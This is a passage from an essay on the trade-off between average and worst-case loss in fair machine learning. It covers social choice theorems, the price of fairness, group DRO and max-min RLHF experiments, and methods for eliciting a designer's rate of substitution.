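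If levels are comparable but sizes are not, the rule becomes extreme. Consider two conflicts between a worse-off and a better-off person:

- The worse-off person's loss falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and the other's rises from 0.10 to 0.40.
- The worse-off person's loss falls from 0.50 to 0.41, and the other's rises from 0.39 to 0.40.

Most people would judge these two cases differently. But the four numbers come in the same order in both cases, so a designer who knows only the order has to decide them the same way. D'Aspremont and Gevers add a condition that people whom a choice doesn't affect should have no influence on it. They prove that either the worse-off person wins every such conflict or the better-off person does. A minimal fairness condition excludes the second possibility and leaves leximax for losses, the rule that compares the largest losses first, then the next largest, and so on.

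If the worse-off person has priority in every conflict between two people, then one person also has priority over thousands. D'Aspremont and Gevers credit this argument to the economist Peter Hammond, who published it in 1976. Suppose three people have losses of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10. Under this rule, losses of 0.495, 0.40 and 0.10 are better, and losses of 0.49, 0.40 and 0.40 are better still. The first person's loss has fallen by 0.01 while the other two people's losses have risen by 0.30 each, and the chain can continue through any number of people. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) extended this reasoning to other ideas of equity, showing that a principle adopted for two-person conflicts governs every choice.

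Hammond's chain leads anyone who accepts the two-person principle to the extreme result, even if they know the exact size of every loss. In this version, the absolute priority comes from a moral premise rather than a limit on what the designer can measure. People who weigh the sizes of losses will reject that premise at the first step.

Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (1978), considered the case where both levels and sizes are comparable. He kept the condition about unaffected people and added continuity, which means tiny changes in losses shouldn't reverse a ranking. These conditions again lead to the utilitarian rule. Leximax fails only continuity: it ranks losses of 0.50 and 0.10 above losses of 0.50 and 0.40, but reverses the ranking if the 0.50 in the second pair falls to 0.4999.

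### Where a finite rate fits

Minimising A + rM meets all of Maskin's conditions except the one about unaffected people. As the earlier case of many small gains showed, a constant rate gives someone extra protection from a grave loss only if nobody else is already as badly off. The loss of a third person, whom the choice doesn't affect, can therefore change which option is chosen. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a good reason to reject a constant rate, however well they can measure losses.

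Without that condition, rules between the average and the maximum are possible. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, draws on a full description of such rules that he published in 1980 and explains that they all treat large inequalities in the same way as small ones. If utilities of 8 and 14 are as good as 10 and 10, then so are 9 and 12, or 6 and 18. A constant rate of 0.5 produces exactly these ties, since the average plus half the minimum is 15 in every case. A theorem that Mongin and Pivato adapt from decision theory implies that any such rule that is also continuous and averse to inequality must be a version of min-of-means, the family described earlier that includes constant rates.

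Other compromises require more measurement. The tilted objective has the same form as the Kolm–Pollak family of rules, which *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) surveys. These rules meet the conditions about continuity and unaffected people. Maskin's theorem does not apply to them because halving every loss can change which option they select, so they make sense only if the unit of loss is meaningful. A power mean works with any unit, but it compares ratios of losses and so needs a meaningful zero.

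Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, object that the standard theorems do not distinguish a real change in well-being from a change in its unit of measurement. Suppose one policy gives two people well-being of 40 and 70, another gives them 50 and 50, and a society prefers the first for its higher total. If everyone's well-being then halves, the first policy gives 20 and 35 and the second gives 25 and 25. The society now prefers the second policy, because the society gives priority to the worst-off whenever anyone falls below 30. The theorems rule out this reversal because doubling the unit would also halve the numbers, and a change of unit shouldn't change anyone's preference.

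Morreau and Weymark propose recording the scale along with the numbers, so that a rule can respond to a real fall in well-being but ignore a change of units. A designer who measures losses in dollars can easily do this, because they know whether losses have really doubled or a colleague has switched currencies. They can therefore let their rate vary with the stakes.

### How far this supports an infinite rate

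If a designer can tell only who is worse off, no finite rate is meaningful, and the theorems rule out almost every option except leximax. Arrow disliked maximin but granted that it is "epistemologically less demanding" than adding up utilities.

But this defence doesn't cover most of the methods that Rigobon criticises. Diana and colleagues average losses within groups and then minimise overall error under a cap, so they rely on the sizes of losses twice. Even a designer who uses the average only to break ties between minimax models relies on those sizes. The defence works for leximax applied to individuals without lotteries, a method hardly anyone uses.

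Ranking people by how badly off they are can also be difficult. Arrow gives the example of a person with haemophilia who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year. This person and a healthy person with the same income aren't equally well off, but someone has to weigh health against money to say how much income would make them so. He adds that if Rawls could solve this problem with a single index of advantage, a utilitarian could add up the same index across people. D'Aspremont and Gevers similarly call the apparent saving in information "illusory" once any comparisons between people are allowed.

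A comparison can be meaningful even if nobody has made it yet. Roberts points out that someone who thinks the sizes of gains and losses are meaningful but unknown can estimate them, from incomes for instance, instead of adopting a rule that ignores them. He cites Amartya Sen's remark that Nero surely gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. We can be confident of that without measuring anyone's suffering exactly.

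Designers are often in a better position than this, because they can estimate the extra interest a borrower pays after a wrong prediction, or the days a patient spends in hospital after a missed diagnosis. These figures are imperfect measures of harm, since $100 matters more to a poor borrower than to a rich one, but a rough range may be enough. In the earlier example, a designer whose rate is 1 chooses Model F over Model E whether harm is proportional to the loss or to its square. Only designers with rates below 0.5 have to decide which scale is right.

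## What does giving all weight to the worst case cost in practice?

Giving all weight to the worst-off can greatly worsen the average outcome, even when a designer knows the size of every loss. In theory, the rule can destroy almost all of a population's welfare. In experiments, it has usually lowered average accuracy by a few points, and it has worked best where the designer had plenty of data on the worst-served group. With little data, a group may look worst off only because of sampling error.

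### The price of fairness

In 2011, the operations researchers Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis defined the price of fairness as the share of total utility that a planner loses by choosing a fair allocation over the one with the highest total. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) reviews and extends their results. One of the fair allocations is max-min, which raises the lowest utility as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. For n people, its price is at most

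1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

The bound holds when utilities are never negative, everyone has the same best attainable utility, and the set of attainable utilities is convex, as it is when the planner can use lotteries. It is tight, meaning that for every n, max-min loses exactly this much in some problem. The table compares it with the tight bound for proportional fairness, which maximises the product of everyone's utilities.

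| People | Largest loss under max-min | Largest loss under proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 36% | 25% |
| 9 | 64% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81% |

To see where such losses come from, suppose a therapist has one hour for three patients. Two need half an hour each for the full benefit, the third needs the whole hour, and each patient's benefit is proportional to the time they get. If a full benefit counts as 1, treating only the first two gives a total of 2. Max-min gives them 15 minutes each and the third patient 30 minutes, so everyone gets half the benefit and the total is 1.5. The loss is 25%, which equals the bound for three people.

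If five patients need 12 minutes each and four need the whole hour, the total falls from 5 to 1.8 because most of the hour now goes to people who gain little from each minute.

These losses can also be expressed as rates of substitution. For each unit it adds to the minimum, max-min lowers average benefit by a third of a unit in the clinic with three patients and by 1.8 units in the clinic with nine. If 50 patients could share the hour and each get the full benefit, while another 49 each needed the whole hour, the loss would be 24 units. A designer whose rate is 2 would follow max-min with nine patients but not with 99. A designer with an infinite rate would follow it in both cases, giving up 96% of the total benefit with 99 patients.

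The loss in total utility can be larger still when some people could gain far more than others. For this case, the 2025 manuscript uses a version of max-min that compares people by the fraction of their own best outcome they get. It finds that the loss is largest when one person could gain a lot and everyone else very little. Suppose ten people share a resource that one of them could turn into 1,000 units of utility and the others into 1 unit each. Giving everyone a tenth of it produces 100.9 units in total, compared with 1,000 if that one person gets it all. Dividing it so that everyone gets equal utility would produce only about 1.1 units in total.

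All these figures describe the least favourable problem that fits the assumptions, and real problems can be much more favourable. The manuscript cites 2014 work by Dickerson and colleagues, who showed that the price of fairness is small in a standard model of kidney exchange.

### When the worst group is only unlucky

The planner in these examples knows everyone's utility, but a model's designer has to estimate losses from a sample. Suppose a model's true error is 20% in each of 20 groups, and the designer tests it on 100 people from each. Each estimate has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points. Most estimates will be close to 20%, but the highest will typically be about 27%.

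A designer with an infinite rate would accept any increase in average error to reduce that 27%, although nothing is wrong with how the model treats the group. A finite rate limits this unnecessary increase. At a rate of 0.2, the designer would let average error rise by at most 1.4 points to remove the whole 7-point gap. Before changing the model, they can also measure the group's error again on new people, and it will probably be near 20%.

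Small groups are the most likely to cause such false alarms. A group of 25 has a standard error of 8 points, so it will often appear to be the worst-served group, and nearly as often the best-served.

On the data used for training, the error goes the other way. A flexible model partly memorises those cases, so its measured loss is too low, especially for small groups. Diana and colleagues prove a limit on how far a group's measured error can be from its error on new cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference for any model in the family is at most a constant times

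√[(log(1/δ) + d log n) / n],

where n is the number of people from that group in the sample and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of models is. For the worst-case error, the smallest group determines the limit. Halving it takes roughly four times as many people from that group, and a million more people from the other groups would not tighten it at all.

The average error rate is much easier to estimate than a small group's error rate. If both are 20% and a sample of 10,000 people includes a group of 100, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points for the average and 4 percentage points for the group.

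### Outliers and wrong labels

When the worst case is the largest loss for any individual, a single record can decide which model is best. Rigobon observes that a Rawlsian designer has to judge a model by its performance on outliers, whereas other data scientists may discard them as noise. But a large loss can also come from a corrupted record.

Suppose a designer has to make the same salary prediction for all 1,000 people in a dataset. Their true salaries are spread evenly between 20,000 and 40,000, but someone has mistakenly entered one as 3,000,000. The mean minimises average squared error, and the mistake raises it from about 30,000 to about 33,000. The minimax prediction is the midpoint between the lowest and highest salaries, which rises from 30,000 to 1,510,000.

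Wrong labels can do similar damage in yes-or-no predictions. If two people have identical records and a clerk mistakenly marks one of them as a defaulter, a model that predicts one half for everyone has the lowest possible maximum squared error, as shown earlier. A pure minimax designer would then have no reason to prefer any other model, even with thousands of correct records. Averaging within groups reduces the effect of such mistakes. One wrong label changes the measured error of a group of 50 by 2 percentage points, and that of a group of 5,000 by 0.02 percentage points.

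Even with perfect records, worst-case training may produce models that vary more from one sample to the next. Rigobon conjectures that this variance never falls as the tilt parameter λ rises, but notes that nobody has proved it. He is concerned because a very large λ makes the fit of a linear regression, for example, depend almost entirely on the people with the largest loss.

The conjecture is plausible for data with long tails, but it can't be true in general. The simplest regression predicts a single number for everyone. With squared error, that number moves from the mean to the midpoint of the extremes as λ rises. Over repeated samples of 100 people from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.1 and that of the midpoint is about 0.3. But if outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.029 for the mean and 0.007 for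 the midpoint. The extremes are very informative when outcomes have hard limits, because nearly every sample comes close to them.

### Networks that fit all their training data

Engineers developed a method that is mathematically the same as minimax group fairness, mainly to protect models against changes in the population. They call it group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on large neural networks, using three datasets that each contain a misleading clue:

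- *Waterbirds*. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most of the waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land.
- *CelebA*. The network has to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- *MultiNLI*. The network has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples contain such a word when the second sentence does follow.

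With standard settings, the networks learned almost every training example, including those in the worst-served group, so average and maximum training loss were both close to zero. Models like these score almost the same on either objective, and a designer therefore has equally little reason to change the model whether their rate is 0.1 or infinite.

On new examples, though, the networks still did poorly on the rare groups. Accuracy in CelebA's worst group was 41.1% under both ordinary training and group DRO. In MultiNLI's worst group, it was 65.7% under ordinary training and 66.4% under group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brought no improvement in this setting, but on Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%. The two methods may have reached different models among the many that fit the training data.

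The methods gave clearly different results once the researchers added strong regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly, by penalising large weights or ending training early. The training objective then affects which groups' images the network gets wrong. With a strong penalty on large weights, ordinary training on CelebA classified only 40.4% of the worst group's training images and 37.8% of its test images correctly. Group DRO classified 93.4% and 86.7% correctly.

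A fairer comparison lets each method use its best settings. The table also includes reweighting, the equal sampling of groups described earlier.

| Dataset | Training | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Average points given up per point gained by the worst group, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 97.0 | 63.7 | |
| | Reweighted | 95.1 | 88.0 | 0.08 |
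| | Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 0.13 |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 94.9 | 47.8 | |
| | Reweighted | 92.9 | 83.3 | 0.06 |
| | Group DRO | 92.9 | 88.9 | 0.05 |
| MultiNLI | Ordinary | 82.8 | 66.4 | |
| | Reweighted | 81.2 | 64.8 | Worse on both |
| | Group DRO | 81.4 | 77.7 | 0.12 |

This is good evidence for worst-case training. Anyone with a rate above 0.13 would prefer group DRO to ordinary training on all three datasets, and Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO takes less than 5% longer to run. But if such a modest rate is enough to justify group DRO, there is reason to doubt that the designer needs an infinite one. On Waterbirds, moving from reweighting to group DRO lowers average accuracy by 0.47 points for each point the worst group gains, so a designer whose rate is 0.3 would stop at reweighting.

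A small change in accuracy can also mean a large change in the number of mistakes. Average accuracy on Waterbirds falls by only 3.5 points under group DRO, but the error rate more than doubles, from 3.0% to 6.5%.

Regularisation didn't entirely remove the disadvantage of small groups. In one Waterbirds network, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. When they set C too high, the small groups did better but the large ones did worse.

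### Small groups in recent work

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that low training loss for a minority group doesn't guarantee high accuracy on new cases, and that focusing on the group with the highest loss can produce a biased classifier.

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) applies group DRO to medical scans. One of its groups, women with squamous cell carcinoma, has only five training examples, so a single case changes the group's measured error by 20 percentage points. On small datasets, the method can put nearly all its weight on one hard group if it updates the weights too quickly. The paper prevents this by penalising the weights' Kullback–Leibler divergence from equality, the same penalty that limits the adversary in the tilted objective described earlier. In effect, the penalty stabilises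 the method by replacing an infinite rate of substitution between groups with a finite one.

Worst-case training can also shift much of the computing to a small share of the problems. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by how often a language model solves them and updates the groups as the model learns. By step 300, more than 80% of one model's attempts were going to groups that contained less than 20% of the problems. On average, a problem in those groups was therefore getting more than 16 times as many attempts as a problem outside them.

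### Language models and conflicting preferences

Companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. When people disagree, a single reward model mostly reflects the majority's preferences.

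Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tested a reward model with two simulated groups of users. The model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices when the groups were the same size, but only 42%, worse than a coin toss, when the first group was ten times as large.

Their alternative first sorts people into groups by their choices and learns a reward model for each group. At every training step, it then finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

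The researchers tried this on three pairs of groups with different preferences. The table shows how often a judge, using each group's own preferences, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Pair | One reward model, 10:1 mix: first and second group (%) | One reward model, even mix (%) | Max-min (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.1 and 45.1 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 57.5 and 60.0 |
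| 2 | 54.0 and 46.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.5 and 56.0 |
| 3 | 56.0 and 45.0 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 57.8 and 55.6 |

The middle column is a better baseline for the max-min models than the 10:1 mix, because those models learned their rewards from an even mix of users. Compared with the middle column, max-min training raised the second group's win rate by 2 to 8 points and the first group's slightly. The second group's gain was 10 to 15 points when measured against the 10:1 mix, and the first group's win rate didn't fall.

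The evidence is limited because GPT-4 both played the users and acted as the judge, and because the test used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points. Some of the benefit may come from learning separate rewards rather than from favouring the worse-off group. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) finds in a controlled experiment that learning separate rewards improves accuracy across groups and narrows the gaps between them.

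In a smaller experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. The majority wanted positive reviews, and the minority, which supplied 20% of the data, wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced reviews that did not reflect the minority's preference, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The majority gave up little, partly because the two preferences are compatible. A minority that wanted negative reviews would have been much harder to satisfy.

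*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review experiment with smaller minorities and found that max-min training served them worse. The two groups did comparably well only when the minority share reached about 20%, as in the original experiment. The training was meant to help the minority, but there were too few comparisons to learn what the minority wanted.

One solution is to learn the features that all groups care about from everyone's data, and to use each group's data only to learn how much weight that group gives each feature. The bound on the estimation error then depends on the size of the whole dataset instead of the size of each group's data. Compared with the earlier max-min method, this raised win rates by up to 20%. The designer still gives the worst-off group full priority, but has a better estimate of what would help it.

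*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) makes a theoretical case for max-min training. Suppose a share ε of users hold a rare kind of preference that is already the hardest to satisfy, and a policy takes a benefit of Δ from each of them and gives Δ to each other user. If ε is below one half, this raises the average by (1 − 2ε)Δ, so the policy scores higher under an average objective. It also lowers the minimum by Δ, so the policy scores lower under a max-min objective.

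This is a good argument against looking only at the average, but a rate of 1 is also enough to reject the policy, since 1 − 2ε is always below 1. If ε is 1%, a rate of 1 gives each of the rare users 101 times the weight of anyone else, which is still far from infinite.

A language model may not have to trade average benefit for worst-case benefit, because it can give different people different answers. Suppose half of all users get a benefit of 1 from one response and 0 from another, and the reverse holds for the other half. Any policy that ignores this difference gives an average benefit of 0.5, but if each user's type is known, choosing the response to match gives everyone a benefit of 1.

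Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed an algorithm for giving all weight to the worst-served group when groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees and measured each group's distortion, which is the benefit the group would get from the best single policy for its members divided by the benefit it actually gets. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.28 under a standard method that treats everyone alike and 1.08 under the new one. The group therefore got about 93% of the benefit its best policy would give, instead of 78%. Every other group they evaluated also improved.

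Under this approach, if a group's share of users is halved, the designer still needs about twice as many comparisons in total to keep the same guarantee for that group. Even unlimited comparisons can leave a gap, because choosing one response over another doesn't show how strongly a person prefers it. The gap nearly disappears if almost everyone in the group has the same favourite response and the model is free to give it.

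The designer also has to know which groups a user belongs to and be allowed to use that information. Diana and colleagues point out that it can be illegal to use protected attributes such as race or sex to make predictions in credit and insurance, so a lender may have to choose one model for everyone.

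## How could a designer find the right rate, and whose view should count?

A lender that must use one model for everyone needs a rate of substitution, but few people could name theirs. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, frames the general question as how much of one objective a decision-maker would give up for a fixed improvement in another. Since the 1970s, decision analysts have estimated people's rates from simpler judgments about particular exchanges, but these methods can't determine whether those people should set the rate.

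### Judging one exchange at a time

The surrogate worth trade-off method comes from water engineering, where Haimes and Hall (1975) applied it to a model of water quality. For average and worst-case loss, it would work as follows:

1. The analyst computes a series of points on the frontier and the cost along the frontier at each one.
2. At each point, the analyst states both losses and offers a further small exchange. The person rates it from −10 to +10. A positive number means they want the exchange, a negative number means they would refuse it, and zero means they are indifferent.
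3. The analyst fits a line to the answers and finds where it crosses zero. At that point, the exchange on offer matches the person's own rate.

Suppose the frontier is the earlier curve A(M) = 0.10 + 2.5(0.40 − M)², and someone gives these answers.

| Worst-case loss now | Fall in M offered | Approximate rise in A required | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.002 | +6 |
| 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.004 | +3 |
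| 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.006 | −2 |
| 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.008 | −5 |

The fitted line crosses zero at a rate of about 0.53, so this person should deploy the model with a worst-case loss of about 0.295. They never had to consider rates in the abstract or exchanges that no available model could achieve.

Lindsay, Perlack and Willis, in *Decisions with Competing Objectives*, tried the method on the real problem of disposing of 96,000 tons of Boston's sewage sludge a year. The city could dump the sludge at sea, burn it or spread it on land. The researchers computed 36 efficient mixtures of the three, then showed three hypothetical decision-makers the cost, environmental impact and uncertainty of each mixture. They hid the disposal methods so that a dislike of incinerators, say, couldn't affect the answers. A fairness analyst could similarly hide the names of the groups.

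| Decision-maker | Dollars per unit of impact | Dollars per unit of uncertainty | Net cost of preferred plan | Impact of preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,779 | 27,908 | $3.72 million | 48.95 |
| 2 | 11,435 | 51,403 | $3.77 million | 47.30 |
| 3 | 14,511 | 34,764 | $3.73 million | 48.60 |

The second decision-maker's rate for uncertainty was 84% higher than the first's, but the costs of their preferred plans differed by only 1.4%. Lindsay and colleagues call their results illustrative, and three stand-ins can't show how much real officials would disagree. Still, the example shows why it may be better to compare people's preferred plans than to argue over their rates.

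Only the zero on the scale has a clear meaning. One person's +6 may express the same enthusiasm as another's +2, so an analyst who averages a group's answers gives more influence to people who use extreme numbers.

### Choosing between two models

An even simpler method is to ask someone which of two models they prefer. If they have a constant rate and prefer Y to both X and Z on the earlier menu, their rate is between 0.2 and 2. If those are the only models available, the analyst doesn't need a more precise estimate.

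A company that wants to use the same rate for other products needs a narrower range, which it can get by asking the person about hypothetical models. For example, would they accept a rise of 0.063 in average loss for a fall of 0.10 in worst-case loss? If so, their rate is at least 0.63, and the company can next ask about a worse exchange. Four such questions can narrow the range until its upper end is only about 15% above its lower end.

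If the rate varies along the frontier, the analyst needs to trace indifference curves instead. In *Making Trade-Offs*, MacCrimmon and Siu (1974) published an interactive computer program that does this. They reported that the curves matched people's later choices surprisingly well. Comparing curves with later choices is a useful test for any such method.

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, use comparisons to recover a person's whole scoring rule for classifiers, which are models that sort people into categories. They assume that the person minimises (1 − λ) times the cost of mistakes plus λ times the gaps between groups. This λ is a weight between 0 and 1, not Rigobon's tilt parameter. Their procedure has three stages:

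1. The person compares classifiers that have the same error rates for every group. There are no gaps between groups, so the choices depend only on which mistakes the person considers worse.
2. The person compares classifiers that make the same prediction for everyone in some groups, while the error rates of the other groups vary. Together with the first set of answers, these choices show which gaps matter most to the person.
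3. The program guesses several values of λ, finds the best classifier for each, and asks the person to compare them. It discards the part of the range that the answers rule out and repeats the process.

The third stage takes a few dozen comparisons to find λ to within about 0.001. The whole procedure takes several hundred, even with only two groups and two categories. Hiranandani and colleagues tested it on randomly generated scoring rules, with a computer answering according to each rule. The procedure recovered the rules closely and ranked 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets almost perfectly. But people may get tired or change their minds while answering several hundred questions. They also make mistakes on easy comparisons, while the procedure's guarantee allows for wrong answers only when two classifiers have nearly equal scores.

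The scoring rule also penalises gaps rather than worst-case loss, so a high λ can favour levelling down. A designer who wants to know r should show people the average and worst-case losses directly.

Hiranandani and colleagues suggest that a company could let its users judge two classifiers by deploying both and seeing which produces more engagement. This wouldn't be a neutral way to find a rate. If the company adds up engagement over all users, it already gives each user's response equal weight, which is the utilitarian answer. A model that drives away a small, badly served group could easily have the higher total.

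Another way to ask fewer questions is to choose each one by how much its answer is likely to reveal. Chen did this with online workers who judged how to allocate scarce medical resources over a series of decisions. A fixed questionnaire would be poorly suited to such cases, because people may think that who should get the next treatment depends on who got the last one.

### Questions about risk

Rigobon suggests choosing a model according to the risk appetite of the people it affects. The tilted objective makes this possible because λ measures a person's risk aversion behind the veil. An analyst could ask people what certain loss would be as bad as an even chance of a loss of 0 or 1. Someone who answers 0.5 is indifferent to risk, so their λ is near 0. An answer of 0.62 gives a λ of 1, and 0.75 gives about 2.4.

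Applied to the menu, with a tenth of the population in the worst-off group under every model, the answers lead to these choices:

| Certain loss judged as bad as the gamble | Implied λ | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to about 0.835 | Below 4.1 | X |
| About 0.835 to 0.97 | 4.1 to 24 | Y |
| Above 0.97 | Above 24 | Z |

Every λ from 24 to infinity corresponds to an answer between 0.97 and 1, so a single question about this gamble can't distinguish someone with a high finite λ from someone who cares only about the worst outcome. The analyst would need to make the bad outcome much less likely and see whether the person still refuses to risk it.

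People also differ widely in their attitudes to risk. Michaeli's *On Measuring Welfare 'Behind a Veil of Ignorance'* cites a 2007 study by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, who estimated risk aversion from people's choices of insurance deductible. They measured relative risk aversion, which compares outcomes by their ratio, as Arrow's formula does. The mean was 97.22 and the median was 0.37. Behind a veil, someone with the median value would give a person with half of another's income about 1.3 times the weight. Someone with the mean value would give that person about 10²⁹ times the weight. A designer who set the rate by average risk aversion would therefore be a Rawlsian in practice, even though most people in the sample were close to utilitarian.

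Michaeli avoids averaging by letting members of a society veto a decision behind the veil of ignorance. Each member compares an income distribution with a guaranteed income and accepts the distribution if they prefer it. Michaeli assumes that all members are averse to risk, that there is no upper limit on how averse a member can be, and that none would accept any chance of ending up with nothing. Michaeli also assumes that members' relative risk aversion never falls as they get richer.

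If society accepts a distribution over a guaranteed income only when every member prefers it, the result is maximin. For any guarantee above the lowest income in the distribution, some member is cautious enough to prefer the guarantee and can veto the distribution. If society rejects the distribution only when every member prefers the guarantee, the least cautious member decides. Under Michaeli's assumptions, this member values income by its logarithm, so society ranks distributions by their geometric mean. Incomes of 10 and 40 have a geometric mean of 20, so they rank above incomes of 12 and 24, which have a geometric mean of about 17. Maximin favours the second distribution because its lowest income is higher.

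A voting rule can therefore produce an infinite rate even if no member of the society has one. In a real group, the most cautious person's aversion to risk is finite, so a veto on acceptance would produce a high rate but not an infinite one. The veto would still let one unusually anxious person decide for everyone.

### What groups chose in the laboratory

Political scientists have also tried to create something like Rawls's veil and see what people choose. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report experiments with university students in Florida, Manitoba, Maryland and Poland. Each group discussed how a society should distribute income and tried to agree on one of four principles:

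- Maximise the lowest income, which is Rawls's difference principle.
- Maximise the average income.
- Maximise the average, provided that nobody falls below a floor.
- Maximise the average, provided that the range between the highest and lowest incomes stays within a limit.

In most of the experiments, the researchers assigned each student to an income class at random after the group had chosen a principle. In the others, students earned money through a task they knew nothing about when they chose. In both cases, students had money at stake but couldn't tell which principle would pay them most.

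Of the groups, 78% chose an average with a floor. Of the 356 students in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's breakdown, 275 were in groups that chose a floor, 49 in groups that maximised the average, 27 in groups that limited the range, and only 5 in groups that chose the difference principle. Before the discussion, even those five had, on average, scored the floor higher than the difference principle.

In the groups that chose a floor, members had scored it at 24.7 on average before the discussion, compared with 16.3 for the highest average and 7.9 for the highest minimum. These scores are evidence against the explanation that a floor won only because the students had to agree and it was a natural compromise between the average and the minimum.

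In the transcripts, one student worried that maximising the average offered no protection, but asked why anyone would work hard if society maximised the lowest income. Two others argued over whether society should support 10% of its people or only 2%. Their disagreement was about how much to give up for the worst-off, and so about the rate of substitution.

There was much less agreement on how high the floor should be.

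| Site | Groups with a numerical floor | Mean floor | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 10 | $11,272 | $2,608 |
| Manitoba | 13 | $10,269 | $2,962 |
| Maryland | 29 | $10,983 | $3,901 |
| Poland | 9 | $19,733 | $4,413 |

The North American averages are a little above the $10,000 that the experiment treated as a poverty line, while the Polish average is nearly twice as high. To turn a floor into a rate of substitution, an analyst would also need to know how much average income the group expected to lose by raising the floor further. The popularity of floors is good evidence that most students rejected both extremes, but it doesn't show where a designer should set a cap on prediction losses.

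Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that their results have some ethical authority because the students reasoned impartially. They found many differences in background and attitudes between the Polish and North American students, but these didn't predict which principle a group chose. Under comparable conditions, 9 of 12 Polish groups and all 14 North American groups chose a floor. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few groups, only a large one would have been. The participants were also all students, who may expect to earn more than most people and so have more reason to oppose a ceiling on incomes.

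### Insurance or fairness?

Someone who chooses a floor behind a veil may care about fairness or just want insurance. One of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students was confident of earning well outside the laboratory but wanted some protection inside it because the task was unknown. *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance* (Bjerk, 2016) tested for these two motives by varying how much people knew about their future incomes. As uncertainty fell, their preferences for redistribution became more extreme. Bjerk concludes that most people want redistribution mainly as insurance against their own bad luck, not to make outcomes more equal.

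Their answers can still be useful. Arrow and Harsanyi thought a self-interested choice behind the veil was a good guide to justice because the chooser might turn out to be anyone. But a designer who treats the answers as a direct measure of concern for others will probably overestimate that concern.

One way to separate the motives is to ask people who have nothing to gain. In *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness*, Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2013) varied whether the person choosing a tax was affected by it and whether that person knew their own income before tax. They also varied the cost of the tax to the chooser, how much money redistribution wasted, and whether unequal incomes were earned or arbitrary. This let them estimate separate weights for self-interest, insurance and concern about society.

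When judging a prediction model, people may accept a high loss for a borrower who hid their debts but not for one whose records the bank mixed up. A single rate of substitution between average and worst-case loss treats both borrowers the same. If a survey doesn't tell people what caused the loss, they may give answers they would change if they knew.

Researchers can also estimate an individual's rate by varying the price of helping someone. In 2007, the economists Raymond Fisman and Shachar Kariv and the legal scholar Daniel Markovits published an experiment in which people divided money between themselves and others at many prices. Liang and colleagues cite it among the evidence that people differ substantially in how they trade efficiency against equality.

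A version with two strangers would be more useful to a fairness designer, since it removes the chooser's own interest. Suppose someone has 100 tokens to divide, each worth $1 to the first stranger and $3 to the second. A utilitarian gives all of them to the second stranger, who gets $300. A Rawlsian gives 75 to the first and 25 to the second, so that each gets $75. Someone who maximises the product of the two amounts gives 50 tokens to each, so the first gets $50 and the second $150. A researcher can repeat the question with different token values to estimate the exponent in a power formula like Arrow's, and test whether one exponent fits all the answers.

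### What people's answers can justify

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think philosophers have made little progress on justice because they rely on introspection, which is biased by each philosopher's own life. Experiments include people with different experiences, and they can disprove a philosopher's prediction about what ordinary people would choose. If Rawls had claimed that students in a laboratory would adopt the difference principle, these results would be strong evidence against that claim.

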